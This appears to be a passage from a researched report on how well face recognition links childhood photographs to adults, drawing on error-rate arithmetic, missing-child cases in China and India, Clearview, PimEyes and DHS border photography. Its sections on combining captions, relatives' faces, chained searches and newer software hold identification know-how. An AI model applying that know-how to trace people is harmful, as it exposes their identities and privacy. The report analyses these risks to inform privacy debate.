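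At a false accept rate of 0.1%, MagFace missed 0.04% of true pairs among adults and 2.49% among one-to-four-year-olds. True pairs had nearly the same average score in both groups (0.90 for adults and 0.91 for children), but strangers averaged 0.08 among adults and 0.20 among children. The loss therefore came entirely from young faces resembling each other. The design guarantees part of that result, because it compared only pictures of the same age and so excluded any effect of growth. Each true pair also consisted of edited copies of one picture, which are much easier to match than two photographs taken on different days.

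Some of the resemblance may be an artefact. A generator trained on few young children from a given group will make their faces too alike, a limitation Falkenberg and colleagues acknowledge. They used the set only for testing, left training on it for later, and suggest that its variants are not realistic enough to be ideal for training. The set does contain the same invented person at several ages, each with a known label, which the Clarkson experiment seems to have lacked. But a network trained on it would learn how the generator ages faces, which may differ from how real faces grow.

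### Whose photographs the training uses

The fine-tuning experiments confirm that training on some children's photographs makes other children easier to identify. Fine-tuning FaceNet on pictures of 1,119 children improved its matching of 919 others, although nobody could look up any of the 1,119 in the network itself. Children in the training set may also be slightly more exposed, because the network has trained on their faces and will probably match them more reliably if their pictures are also in a gallery.

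Generated faces reduce the number of real photographs developers need, but every generator is trained on some. The Clarkson faces came from a program trained on photographs of real schoolchildren. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, compared every picture in six generated face sets with the real photographs used to train its generator, then inspected the closest 1,500 pairs in each set. All six sets contained faces that several observers agreed showed a real person from the training photographs, some nearly identical to the original picture.

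They also found that almost every generated face matched a real one at the threshold for a FAR of 0.01%. At that threshold, a face compared with 100,000 strangers would match about ten of them by chance, so the pairs that people confirmed by eye are better evidence.

Filtering helps only partly. DCFace, one of the six sets, still contained copies after its makers removed pictures that were too similar to the training photographs. A filter of the kind used at Clarkson should catch a near-copy of a child's photograph, but it could easily miss a generated picture of the same child looking a few years older, for the same reason that face recognition misses such pairs. Hossain and Schuckers have not yet published the similarity limit they used. The results are also hard to check by eye. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left children out of their count because neither software nor people could reliably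 tell whether two pictures showed the same child, even though FFHQ, a collection that many generators learn from, includes a considerable number of young children.

A trained face recognition network can also reveal which collection it learned from. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Have I Seen You?*, trained eleven networks, each on a different set of artificial faces, then ran pictures from all the sets through every network. A network spreads the people in its own training set unusually far apart, which identified the right set in all eleven cases. The same method identified a real collection that the set's generator had drawn on in six of the eleven cases. That result is weak, because FFHQ had contributed to seven of the sets, so always guessing FFHQ would have been right more often.

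A regulator or a parent who had a copy of a collection of children's photographs might use the method to establish that a company had used that collection. The method does not identify individual people, so a stranger could not use it to learn which children were in a training set.

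## What the error rates mean when millions of faces are searched

The match rates from the cohorts, archives and training experiments are for comparing one pair of photographs. Putting a name to a face means comparing it with a whole gallery, and every stranger in the gallery adds another chance of a false match. A rate that looks excellent for one pair can therefore be useless for searching a million faces, but it can still be good enough to identify someone if the searcher already knows a little about them.

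### From one pair to a whole gallery

The expected number of false matches in a search is simple to work out:

false matches = number of strangers in the gallery × FAR

At a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1%, a search of a million faces returns about 1,000 strangers. Grother also gives the chance that a search returns at least one false match, for a gallery of N people:

1 − (1 − FAR)^N

Here 1 − FAR is the chance that one stranger does not match, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that none of N strangers does. When N × FAR is far below 1, the chance of at least one false match is almost exactly N × FAR. Grother's example is a casino that checks visitors against a book of 500 known cheats, at a FAR of one in a million. Each visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of a false match, so with 10,000 visitors a day the casino would wrongly flag about five people. Some programs do not follow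 the formula, and their false matches stay roughly constant as the gallery grows, presumably because they adjust each score to the rest of the gallery.

The equal error rate does not reflect the size of the gallery, because it depends only on comparisons between pairs of faces. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) measured it on galleries of 1,000 to 10,000 faces, using FaceNet templates cut down to a few numbers each. The rate stayed flat as the gallery grew, but the templates needed more numbers to keep ranking the right person first equally often.

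A second formula gives the odds that a particular match is right:

odds that a match is right = prior odds × TAR ÷ FAR

The prior odds are the odds that a given face in the gallery is the right one before the software compares any faces. With one right photograph among a million, they are 1 to 999,999. TAR ÷ FAR is how many times more often the software matches two photographs of the same person than photographs of two different people.

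For the Clarkson schoolchildren photographed 6.5 to 8 years apart, the true accept rate (TAR) was 71.32% at a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1%, so two photos of the same child were 713 times as likely to match as photos of two different children. In a gallery of a million that includes the person sought, the odds that a given match is correct are 713 to 999,999, a probability of about 0.07%. If the searcher knows the person's town and birth year, and only 1,000 people fit, the odds are 713 to 999, a probability of about 42%.

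| Faces searched | Expected false matches | Chance that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |

The 42% is an average over all the matches from many such searches. In a single search, the searcher can also use the number of people matched to judge how likely a match is to be right. With 1,000 faces, about 37% of searches return exactly one person, who is the right one 71% of the time. Another 11% return nobody, and the rest return two or more people, of whom at most one is right. With a million faces, practically every search returns hundreds of people, so the count doesn't help.

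### What the 42% assumes

The calculation assumes that the list contains one photograph of the person. If there is only a 50% chance that it does, a given match is right about 26% of the time. If the person is not on the list, every match is false, as *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) points out. Someone searching with an unknown face usually can't tell whether the person is on the list.

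The calculation also assumes that all strangers are equally likely to match. Clarkson's 0.1% is an average over strangers of all ages in its collection, but a list of school photographs of people born in one year shows only children of the same age. Software confuses children of the same age and sex more often than the average pair. If strangers on the list matched three times as often, only 19% of matches would be right.

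Sex works the same way. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, note that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate and hardly affects searches for women. So knowing that the person is a woman helps less than it seems to, because most of the men would have scored too low to match anyway. Knowing the person's town or school narrows the search far more, because the face reveals little about either.

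By contrast, uncertainty about the TAR hardly matters, because the FAR largely determines the result. The true Clarkson average lies between about 63% and 79%, which would change the share of matches that are correct from 42% to only 39% or 44%. Even a program that never missed a true pair would reach just 50%, because it would still return one false match for each correct one.

The Clarkson pictures also stop at the end of school, but the Australian passport archive includes people photographed at both ten and twenty. The best program matched 84.3% of them, with a false match rate of 0.1% among strangers of the same age and sex. In a list of 1,000 people, half of them of the other sex, that would produce about one false match every two searches, and about 63% of matches would be right. The Clarkson and passport estimates both rest on posed portraits, so neither applies to a search through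 holiday snapshots.

### Captions, relatives and other photographs

Any clue independent of the face multiplies the odds that a match is correct again. Suppose the gallery's captions include first names and the searcher knows the person's first name, which one person in a hundred shares. In the list of 1,000, the odds rise from 0.71 to 71, and a match with that name is right about 99% of the time. People often learn the first name, home town and rough age of a date or new colleague within an hour.

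Calling a match "false" can be misleading when it finds a relative of the person in the photo. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, by Grother, Ngan and Watson, describes a test on a gallery of 12 million mugshots plus a portrait of Mei Ngan. When the gallery was searched with a picture of Ngan's sister, ten programs ranked Ngan first, though with weak scores. A tester counts that as an error, but someone looking for the sister's surname or home town would have come very close. Family albums often show several siblings, so a wrong match within one may still lead to the right family.

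Several photographs of the same person help less than they would if each had an independent chance of matching. Suppose a gallery held two pictures from the right period, each with a 71.32% chance of matching. If the errors were independent, at least one picture would match 92% of the time. If they were perfectly correlated, the second picture would add nothing and the chance would stay at 71%. The actual chance must lie in between, because both comparisons use the same probe, which may be blurred, and the same face, which may have changed more than most. Ngan and Grother plotted individual people's scores over time and found that they differed considerably from person to person, partly because of the quality of the first picture. The chance is closer to 71% for two pictures from one birthday party than for two taken years apart.

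False matches are correlated too, because a stranger who looks like the person at ten will probably look like them at twelve. Accepting only people who match in two separate photographs therefore helps much less than it would if the errors were independent. In that case, the FAR would fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, and 34% of the matches in a million-face gallery would be right instead of 0.07%. More photographs also mean more comparisons. A gallery with five pictures of each of a million people produces about 5,000 false matches per search, although many of them will show the same strangers.

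Running several programs on one picture has the same drawback, since the ten that picked Ngan evidently made the same mistake. Klare (2025) asked in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* how often the ten best programs all fail on the same comparisons, and whether the programs or the people who labelled the pictures are wrong in those cases. Klare works for ROC, a company that sells this software.

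Photographs from the years in between are more useful, because they replace one long gap with several short ones. Singh and colleagues report an average TAR of 95.68% for gaps of 2.5 to 4 years. If a search first matches a picture taken halfway, and a second search from that picture reaches the childhood one, both steps succeed about 92% of the time, compared with 71% for a single jump of up to eight years. (This treats the two steps as independent, which they probably are not quite.)

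Each step also returns false matches with strangers. In a list of 1,000 people, there is about one per step. In a gallery of a million, the first step returns 1,000, and each of them can lead to another 1,000 at the next step. Chained searches therefore need strict thresholds or short lists. The problem doesn't arise when an account already links its owner's pictures, because the owner's posts supply the chain.

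### Stricter thresholds and ranked shortlists

A stricter threshold makes each match more trustworthy but finds fewer people. The best network on the child-to-adult pairs from the Large Age-Gap collection matched 29.7% of them at a FAR of 0.01%. In a list of 1,000, it would fail to find the person seven times in ten, but 75% of its matches would be right, a higher share than in the Clarkson example. In a list of a million, it would return 100 strangers, and only 0.3% of its matches would be right.

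For half of the matches in a million-face gallery to be right, TAR ÷ FAR has to reach a million, for example with a TAR of 50% and a FAR of one in two million. Current programs can operate at such settings with good photographs of adults. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 30% more accurate now than in 2010* reports that in NIST's 2014 test, making the gallery ten times larger multiplied the miss rate by only about 1.2. Stricter settings seem to raise the miss rate more for children's photographs. Among the Clarkson children, cutting the FAR tenfold raised misses from 4.5% to 17.8%, almost four times as many. The comparison is loose because the tests and the software differ, but it fits the idea that growth has already brought the scores of many true pairs close to the threshold.

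A searcher can also ignore the threshold and look through the highest-ranked faces. In the list of 1,000, the right picture scores above the 0.1% threshold 71% of the time, and only about one stranger also does. A shortlist of eight would therefore include the right person in at least 71% of searches. Among a million faces, the same picture could rank anywhere in the first thousand or so. Ranking uses differences between scores that a threshold ignores, but someone then has to choose among the faces. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to distinguish from a false match, so a human had to decide.

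People are not especially good at that choice. In research that Argueta and colleagues review, professional examiners found the right person in a list of eight about 70% of the time. Examiners given lists of 10, 50 and 100 made more false identifications and fewer correct ones as the list got longer. Better software may make the job harder, because the wrong candidates it returns look more like the person being searched for.

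Argueta and colleagues tested how gallery size affects eyewitnesses, using police-style line-ups of six photographs. They replaced the culprit's picture with that of the most similar stranger ArcFace found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 mugshots. The larger the gallery, the more often witnesses picked the innocent stranger, and the more confident they were. The experiment used only eight suspects, and all the faces were of adult African-American men. The same mechanism should apply to childhood pictures, since a larger gallery of children also contains closer lookalikes. A person reviewing the results of a large search may therefore find the wrong child very convincing.

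### Newer software on old photographs

The calculations so far treat the software as fixed, but it keeps changing. Grother and colleagues report that in NIST's search of 1.6 million faces, with the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of searches, the miss rate of programs from Rank One Computing (now ROC) fell from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that by February 2023, a program from Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in the 12-million mugshot test. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first on the 12-million gallery in NIST's latest round and had cut its errors in searches of visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 submission.

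Klare describes error rates falling exponentially from 2017 to 2022 and more slowly, at a linear rate, since then. In the three years to April 2025, accuracy on one-to-one mugshot comparisons barely changed, while errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera fell by more than two-thirds. The gains have shifted to difficult pictures, which include most family snapshots.

These results mainly concern adults, but NIST also has figures for people photographed as teenagers and searched for as adults. Grother's 2026 talk reports how a Clearview AI program from February 2024 did when it searched 1.6 million border photographs. It missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men whose stored picture had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Few of the 1.6 million strangers can have outscored the right picture in the successful searches, whether NIST counted a high rank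 as success or also required a high score. At MagFace's 0.1% FAR, about 1,600 of them would have matched. The Clarkson calculation is therefore far too reassuring for someone photographed at thirteen or fourteen in decent conditions.

Grother summed up the results by saying that ten years is a long time for a teenager and that some programs did much better than others. In the test, the photos being searched always included one of the right person. If there were only an even chance that they did, a program that ranks the right person first 80% of the time would put the right name first in about four searches out of ten.

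Better facial recognition helps the searcher, because the owner of a stored photograph can run it through each new network and repeat old searches that failed. Grother and colleagues list both steps beside the falling miss rates, as recomputing the templates and looking for new leads in unsolved cases. A failed search today therefore gives the person in the picture no lasting protection, because a later search may succeed, and one success is enough to reveal the link. If a later network kept the 71.32% TAR on eight-year gaps but had a FAR a hundred times lower, 0.001%, the share of correct matches in the list of 1,000 would rise from 42% to 99% with the same photographs.

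An owner who had deleted the pictures and kept only the templates would be worse off, since a new network cannot read old templates. Deleting the pictures may not completely rule out using a new network, though. Liguori (2026) notes in *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, a summary of Grother's talk, that somebody can reconstruct a face from a template. A new network could process the reconstruction, but the reconstruction would lack whatever the old network had discarded.

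Better software cannot recover information that was never in the photograph, and a five-year-old's face may be compatible with many different adult faces. Identical twins show that such limits exist. Klare suspects that software may never tell them apart, though other records can. For young children the evidence is ambiguous. The best program tested on the Australian archive rarely recognized babies ten years later, but it dates from 2017 or earlier. Off-the-shelf networks have matched photographs of toddlers to photographs of the same people as adults far more often than chance, so some information survives.

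Researchers could look for the limit by running successive generations of software on the same child-to-adult pairs. If the miss rate levelled off well above the rate for adults, the missing information would be the likely cause. NIST's ten-year results can't show whether this happens with a picture taken at six, because the youngest people in them were already in their early teens. Any such limit would also apply only to comparing two faces. A person could still be identified by a name in a caption or through later pictures in the same album.

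## What systems in use have shown

Police forces, search companies and border agencies already use facial recognition to match photographs of people as children and as adults, and some of their results are public. A confirmed case shows that a match was possible with the photographs, software and gallery used in that search. Working out how often such searches succeed also requires a count of the failures, which hardly anyone publishes.

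### Missing children in China

Most of the reported cases come from China, where kidnappers have taken small children and sold them to other families. 新民周刊 (2019), a news magazine known in English as Xinmin Weekly, reports that a search for a child who disappeared years ago covers at least several hundred thousand people of the right age in one city or county, and more than ten million in a province.

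At the end of 2017, police began to work on such cases with YouTu, a research laboratory of the internet company Tencent. YouTu's engineers modelled how faces change from birth to eighteen and generated many artificial faces to train a network. The early results were poor, because the engineers had little real data and no established method. They then turned to distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. They trained a network for children's faces to imitate one that already recognized adults well, and to ignore changes due to age as far as possible.

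For each missing child, police took the five people whose faces scored highest, checked them in person and compared their DNA with the parents'. In the first round, police confirmed the identities of four children who had been missing for more than ten years. Three of them had ranked first, and in one case police had only a picture from when the child was a few months old.

Tencent claims 96% accuracy for this network. The figure is "over 96 percent" in China Daily's *Facial recognition aids police efforts* (2019), "as high as 96 percent" in *Facial recognition technology helps track down missing person* (2019) from CHTF, the organisers of a Chinese technology fair, and nearly 96% in the Zhoushan evening paper 舟山晚报 (2023). None of these reports gives a false accept rate (FAR) or the ages or number of people tested. If 96% is the share of pairs judged correctly in a test with equal numbers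 of matching and non-matching pairs, and the errors were split evenly between the two, the network would also wrongly match 4% of strangers, or 40,000 people in a search of a million.

The rankings are much better evidence than the percentage. If the police searched even a few thousand records, chance would almost never put the right child first three times. But the rankings come only from searches that worked, and how many children the police looked for in that round is not public. The hit from a baby picture is unusual but believable. In the Australian passport archive, the best program matched 15% of babies to pictures of themselves taken ten years later, at a permissive threshold.

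In one investigation in Sichuan province, police caught the kidnappers and worked out how many children they had taken, a total that is rarely known. *Facial recognition used to track down abducted children* (Zhang, 2019) reports that the gang abducted 13 children between 2006 and 2014. By August 2019 police had found ten of them, seven with the help of face matching. Face matching helped find 54% of the children, though with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 77%. Other accounts give different totals. 新民周刊, for example, reports ten abducted children, seven of whom police had found.

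Even the 54% does not measure how well the software recognizes faces. It could be too low, because police may have traced the other three before the software could, and no program can find a child whose current picture is missing from the records. It could also be too high, because the seven successes depended on officers checking and discarding the wrong candidates.

For face recognition, the time between the photographs compared matters more than the number of years a child was missing, which is the figure headlines about these cases usually give. In two of the best-known cases, the software had no childhood photograph at all.

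| Person found | Years missing | What the software compared | Time between his own pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu Gui, 2017 | 27 | His pictures at 4 and 10 | About 6 years |
| Gui Hao, 2019 | 10 | His picture at 3 and police records | Up to 10 years |
| Xie Qingshuai, 2023 | 25 | His parents and brother with possible matches | No childhood picture |
| Fang Po, 2026 | 39 | His siblings with population records | No childhood picture |

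The gang took Gui Hao, one of the Sichuan children, in 2009, and he was thirteen when police found him (Zhang, 2019, *Years added to pictures in search for missing kids*). His case therefore provides little evidence about adults. *Cross-age face recognition tech used to find missing child* (Dong, 2019) describes a more relevant case. Kidnappers took a boy in Shenzhen in 2000, police simulated how his face might have changed, and he met his parents again in 2019, when he was working as a chef. Dong does not give his age in the photograph, so the case does not show how young a child can be in a photograph that still works.

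In April 2017, the search company Baidu announced that Fu Gui had been reunited with his birth family. He had registered in 2009 with Baby Come Home, a charity that connects missing children with their families, but his birth family registered only in early 2017, according to China Daily's *Baidu uses AI technology to help abducted child find family* (2017). Baidu's software searched tens of thousands of photographs on the charity's site and produced a shortlist, and a DNA test confirmed the match. China Daily's *Artificial intelligence reunites abducted child and family* (2017) gives his ages in the two matched pictures.

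The software compared two pictures of Fu Gui as a child, taken about six years apart, and never had to match a 33-year-old with a four-year-old. Good programs at the time were well able to match childhood pictures across that gap. The best one in the Australian test matched 77.7% of four-year-olds after five years. Most of the 27 years went by because the two photographs were not in the same collection. This is more worrying for privacy than a direct match between the adult and the four-year-old would have been, because Fu Gui linked himself to the later picture by registering, and that was enough to connect him as an adult to the earlier one.

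### Finding people through their relatives' faces

Someone abducted Xie Qingshuai from his home in Hebei province when he was three months old. *Tech helps reunite missing boy with family* (Yang, 2023) reports that no photograph of him as a baby existed, so his parents' notices carried artists' impressions. The software company DeepGlint instead used photographs of his parents and older brother. According to Sixth Tone's *In Hebei, AI Tech Reunites Abducted Son With Family After 25 Years*, the company explained that relatives' faces tend to be alike, so its program can rank possible matches by how closely they resemble the family. Xie was among the top five, and DNA confirmed his identity.

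The case is therefore evidence that software can match relatives, but not that it can recognize a grown man from his baby picture. According to 舟山晚报, DeepGlint described the case as its fourth success in about six months and said it was still improving its algorithm and had much work left to do. The newspaper itself thought that searching across ages remained very difficult.

Facial recognition can leave investigators with months of checking, as a search in Jiangxi province shows. Fang Po disappeared in 1987 at the age of two, and his family had no picture of him. In 2026 a railway police officer, Wang Ting, combined the facial features that Fang's siblings shared and used them to search population records. 江南都市报's *上饶男子2岁时走失 南昌民警用AI技术找回失散39年的他* (2026), from a Jiangxi newspaper, reports that the program returned more than 1,500 people. Wang spent over two months checking their household registrations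 and family ties before identifying one man, whose DNA matched. Since August 2025, Wang's unit has found 278 missing or abducted children, 22 of them without a photograph.

A person with no childhood photographs online may therefore still be traceable through a sibling or parent who has some. For now, the method depends on resources that private searchers lack. Chinese police can search pictures of a large part of the population, look up where each candidate's household has moved, and ask for a DNA sample. A stranger with the same list of 1,500 faces would have little way to find the right one.

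The checks also affect people who have nothing to do with the case. In August 2026, *梅姨案运用AI人脸识别找回被拐儿童* (潇湘晨报, a Hunan newspaper, 2026) quoted the father of an abducted boy on the "Aunt Mei" trafficking case. He said more than a hundred officers had worked in groups, using face recognition and taking cheek swabs from school students to compare their DNA, and had found nine children. With so much police work involved, outsiders can't tell how much the software contributed. Any wrong candidate may be a schoolchild who gives a DNA sample.

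Some long separations end without face matching. A couple in Liuzhou lost their son in a market in June 2000 and gave DNA samples to the police in 2009. In October 2026 the national database linked them to a man whose DNA was also in it, according to *跨越26年的团圆 广西柳州夫妇终迎被拐幼子归家* (赵 and 彭, 2026), which describes only the DNA comparison. Like a face gallery, a DNA database can find only people who are in it, but DNA matching does not become less accurate as a child grows.

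### What the Delhi police told a court

The Delhi police also acquired face recognition to trace missing children, and some of their failures are on record because a court supervised them. In an apparently successful trial that began on 6 April 2018, the software checked about 45,000 children and recognized 2,930 of them as missing within four days, according to Identity Week's *Delhi police used facial recognition to track down 3000 missing children*. Officers were still trying to reunite the children with their families when that figure appeared, so it probably counted the software's matches before anyone had checked most of them.

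In the same year, however, the police told the Delhi High Court that the software's accuracy was only 2% and "not good", as The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology* reports. At another hearing, the judges heard that it had not helped to solve a single missing-child case. India TV's *Delhi HC expresses disappointment as police fails to trace missing children* reports that 19,916 children had gone missing in the capital in three years and that police had traced 14,756 of them, evidently by other means.

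In August 2019 the judges asked why fewer than 1% of children had been matched. A government ministry replied that the police's version of the software was so poor that it sometimes matched missing boys with girls, according to Press Trust of India's *HC asks Delhi police to consider upgrading its facial recognition software* (2019). The police said they had photographs of missing children from very few states. The judges told the ministry to connect the remaining states, especially Bihar, Assam and West Bengal, because many children from those states end up in Delhi.

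These percentages seem to be shares of all the children checked, not the software's true accept rate (TAR). They would be extremely poor as true accept rates, but most of the children may not have had a picture in the gallery, and even a perfect program cannot find a child whose picture is missing. The matches between boys and girls do point to weak software or a very loose threshold, but nobody can separate the effect of that fault from the effect of missing pictures without knowing how many of the children checked were in the gallery.

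The Delhi police later used face recognition for more than finding missing children. According to The Hindu, their answers to freedom-of-information requests show that they treat any match above 80% similarity as positive. Each program has its own similarity scale, so 80% does not mean an 80% chance that the match is right. The OECD entry *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (September 2026) describes at least 25 people whom the police system placed at a protest while official records showed that they were in jail.

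The police may have replaced the software since 2019, and the protest case does not concern children's photographs, but it shows how people discover false matches. Prison records gave these 25 people an unusually good alibi. Someone wrongly matched to the protest who had been at home alone would have had much more trouble proving it, so the true number of errors was probably higher.

### Why the failures stay out of sight

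Reporters often cover the reunions that follow successful searches, but a failed search produces no event to report. The old photograph stays in the database, and nobody can tell whether the software scored the right person too low or that person was never in the gallery. A DNA test can confirm a match, but people learn of a miss only if someone finds the person another way.

DNA reunions are therefore a good way to measure how often face searches miss a match. After a case like the one in Liuzhou, police could compare any surviving childhood photograph with the man's current identity picture and record whether the software would have found him. Doing this for every DNA reunion, including those where the family had already tried a face search, would give a true accept rate for photographs taken decades apart. The reports of these programmes don't include such a count.

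The organisations that know how often these searches succeed also benefit from publicising the successes. Baidu announced Fu Gui's reunion, and two days after Xie met his parents, DeepGlint posted about its part in finding him. An entry for Tencent's missing-person search at Cannes Lions, the advertising festival, gave the technology's accuracy as 99.8%. That figure may be true of some test, but a company has little reason to choose a hard test for an award entry.

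Suppose one police force runs 25 searches and finds 20 people, while another runs 1,000 searches and also finds 20. The first has succeeded in 80% of its searches and the second in 2%, but both can hold 20 reunions, and the press coverage would look the same. (The second force may simply have searched for more people who were not in its gallery.)

Totals of people found have the same weakness and also combine different kinds of search. By March 2021, users had uploaded more than 420,000 pictures to Baidu's missing-person service, leading to over 12,000 successful searches, or about three for every hundred pictures. Some uploads must have shown the same person, and many people sought were probably not in the database. Police in Fujian credited Tencent's system with finding more than 1,000 people, but such systems had mostly found people who had disappeared recently and whose faces had hardly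 changed.

The 98% success rate that sometimes appears beside these stories is for Tuanyuan, not for face matching. Tuanyuan is an alert system that sends notices about missing children to phones near where they disappeared. Police found 3,901 of the 3,978 children whose details it had published by May 2019, mostly quickly. Dong's article gives the 98% directly after describing Tencent's software, so a reader could easily mistake it for the software's success rate.

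Chen Jianfeng, an official at China's Ministry of Public Security, was more cautious than the companies. He said that face recognition across ages narrows a search from hundreds of thousands of people to hundreds, but that it was still in its infancy and needed more work before nationwide use. In an ordinary case, investigators can probably expect a list closer to his hundreds than to the five candidates per child in Tencent's account.

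Private searches are even harder to count. Someone who uses a face search engine to trace a former partner doesn't announce it, whether or not it works, and that person may never learn how they were found. The published record therefore leaves out nearly all the successes as well as the failures, whereas in missing-child work it leaves out the failures.

### Clearview and a photograph from age fifteen

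The best-known public example of an adult's face leading to an old photograph comes from a television interview in 2020. Hoan Ton-That, who founded Clearview AI, searched the company's collection of more than three billion images for a reporter's face. The results included a picture from a local newspaper in Ireland, taken when the reporter was fifteen. The reporter's producer didn't recognize the person in it, according to CNN Business' *This man says he's stockpiling billions of our photos*.

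This was not a blind test. Ton-That knew whom he would meet and admitted searching for the reporter's pictures beforehand, so he could have seen that the demonstration would work. The newspaper's page also had a caption naming the reporter, so anyone could have found the picture without comparing faces. There is no sign that the demonstration relied on the name, but nobody outside the company can rule it out.

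The reporter also asked for a search on the producer, which seemed to make Ton-That nervous. It found pictures from her private Instagram account, which Ton-That said Clearview had probably copied before she made the account private. His representative had received her name in advance, but he said he had not searched for her face. This search is better evidence than the first that the system could find a person without rehearsal and that it kept pictures after their owner had hidden them. It adds no evidence about childhood photographs, because the report doesn't mention any of her.

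Neither search returned a stranger. At a FAR of 0.1%, a search of three billion pictures would return about three million strangers, so Clearview must have used an extremely strict threshold or shown only the best few results. If the newspaper picture appeared without special help, it scored very highly for a photograph more than ten years old. Such a score is quite plausible, because in NIST's later search of border photographs, a 2024 Clearview program found roughly four in five people from pictures taken in their early teens.

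The caption weakens the demonstration as a test, but it is also why such a picture matters. If a searcher had photographed the reporter in a crowd without knowing who it was, that page would have given the name. A fifteen-year-old whose sports result appears in a local paper today is in the same position, and the newspaper has no practical way to stop a company from copying the page.

Clearview told CNN that more than 600 law enforcement agencies in the United States and Canada were using its software. Its collection of faces has since grown about twentyfold. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* puts it at 60 billion, somewhat fewer than the company claims. Clearview sells mainly to police, so an ordinary person who wants to trace someone needs another service.

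### PimEyes and its block on children

Anyone can upload a picture of a face to PimEyes, and the service lists web pages where the same face seems to appear. In October 2023 the company claimed a database of nearly three billion faces and about 118,000 searches a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children's faces* (2023).

That month PimEyes began to block searches for children. Its chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, said the block had been planned since he acquired the site in 2021, but the company fully deployed it only after a New York Times article on the threats AI poses to children. The company had earlier banned more than 200 accounts for inappropriate searches of children's faces, according to Slashdot's *Face Search Engine PimEyes Blocks Searches of Children's Faces*, which quotes the Times report. Human rights organisations working on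 children's issues could still search for minors. IAPP's *PimEyes bans children's biometric searches* (2023) describes the block as part of the company's "no harm policy".

The block depends on a program that estimates age from a face. Gobronidze said that it worked well for children under 14 but had "accuracy issues" with teenagers. Teenagers are also the minors whose pictures face recognition can most easily match with later ones. From age 14 onwards, the best program in the Australian archive matched more than 93% of pairs taken ten years apart.

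This kind of block also protects people only while they are children. It stops someone from uploading a ten-year-old's picture, but an adult's face will pass the age check, and the search can then return that adult's childhood pictures if they are in the database. To prevent this, the company would have to remove children's pictures from the database. An adult searching for their own old photographs might welcome such results, but the service cannot easily tell that person from a stranger who uploads the same portrait.

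PimEyes was still operating in the autumn of 2026. Its home page, *Face Search And Reverse Image Search Engine*, describes a search of billions of images, open to everyone, with results in less than five seconds. Users can upload up to five photographs at once, which gives the software more chances to match an old picture than a single photograph would. The page also advertises "99.5% Search Accuracy" without defining it or giving separate figures for childhood and recent pictures.

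Köver (2026) reports in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that PimEyes is still available to users, although the European Union has banned certain kinds of face databases for more than a year, and that the responsible German agency has said little about it.

### Migrant children and the US border

Governments can photograph a child repeatedly under controlled conditions and link each picture to an identity. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) considered using such photographs to study how well software recognizes children as they age. In June 2024 John Boyd, an assistant director in its biometrics office, asked at a conference whether the department would recognize a six-year-old it had first met at the southern border at age four. MIT Technology Review made the idea public that August, and Biometric Update's *DHS biometrics collected from migrant kids could solve FRT training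 dataset shortfalls* summarizes its report.

Boyd wanted large sets of pictures of known children, taken under controlled conditions, to fill gaps in the available training data. He told the magazine that these would include children "down to the infant". Because the work counted as research, many of the department's usual restrictions on face recognition would not have applied. Boyd told the magazine that his office was funding the work but had not begun collecting the pictures, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *US exploring using facial recognition on migrant children at Mexico border*.

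The department then denied the plan. In a statement to PetaPixel, reported in *Homeland Security Plans to Scan Migrant Children's Faces to Train AI* (2024), it said that it did not collect facial images from children under 14 and had "no current plans to do so", either for operations or for research. NBC 7 corrected its story to include the denial. The denial conflicts with Boyd's account, and Techdirt's *DHS* notes that Boyd spoke on the record and in front of witnesses. A former border official also told MIT Technology Review that every migrant processing centre he had visited collected biometrics from everyone, including children. This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show that anyone used the data for research.

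The Clarkson and Australian tests already suggest that facial recognition could probably identify the child in Boyd's example, because good programs matched 80% to 98% of pairs of posed portraits taken at about those ages. The programs failed to match most babies, so data on babies would have been the most useful to researchers.

About 339,000 children arrived at the US border with Mexico in 2022, and MIT Technology Review calculated that enrolling even 1% of them would create a collection far larger than nearly all those used for research on ageing faces. That would be roughly 3,400 children, ten times as many as at Clarkson but fewer than the 7,473 in one of the Indian sets. Collecting pictures at the border would also have provided older children, longer gaps between pictures and a steady supply of new ones. Lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union doubted that frightened children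 and their guardians could give meaningful consent.

The age limit in the denial did not last. On 27 October 2025, US Customs and Border Protection, which is part of the department, issued a rule that lets it photograph all non-citizens entering or leaving the country, including children under 14, who had been exempt. The rule took effect on 26 December 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. US citizens can decline to be photographed. The rule's stated purpose is to compare faces at the border, and it does not prove that the department has revived Boyd's research. But a child who crosses at four, seven and eleven may now leave a series of dated pictures under one identity, which such research needs.

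The department has also proposed collecting more biometric data from children in other immigration procedures. According to *DHS offers "disturbing new excuses" to seize kids' biometric data, expert says*, the proposal would extend some processes to children under 14 and allow criminal background checks on children.

Immigration agents also use face recognition far from the border. The State of Illinois and the City of Chicago have sued the Department of Homeland Security, partly over its use of a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The app photographs a face or scans fingerprints and compares them with several government databases. Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* describes the claims, which are allegations, not court findings.

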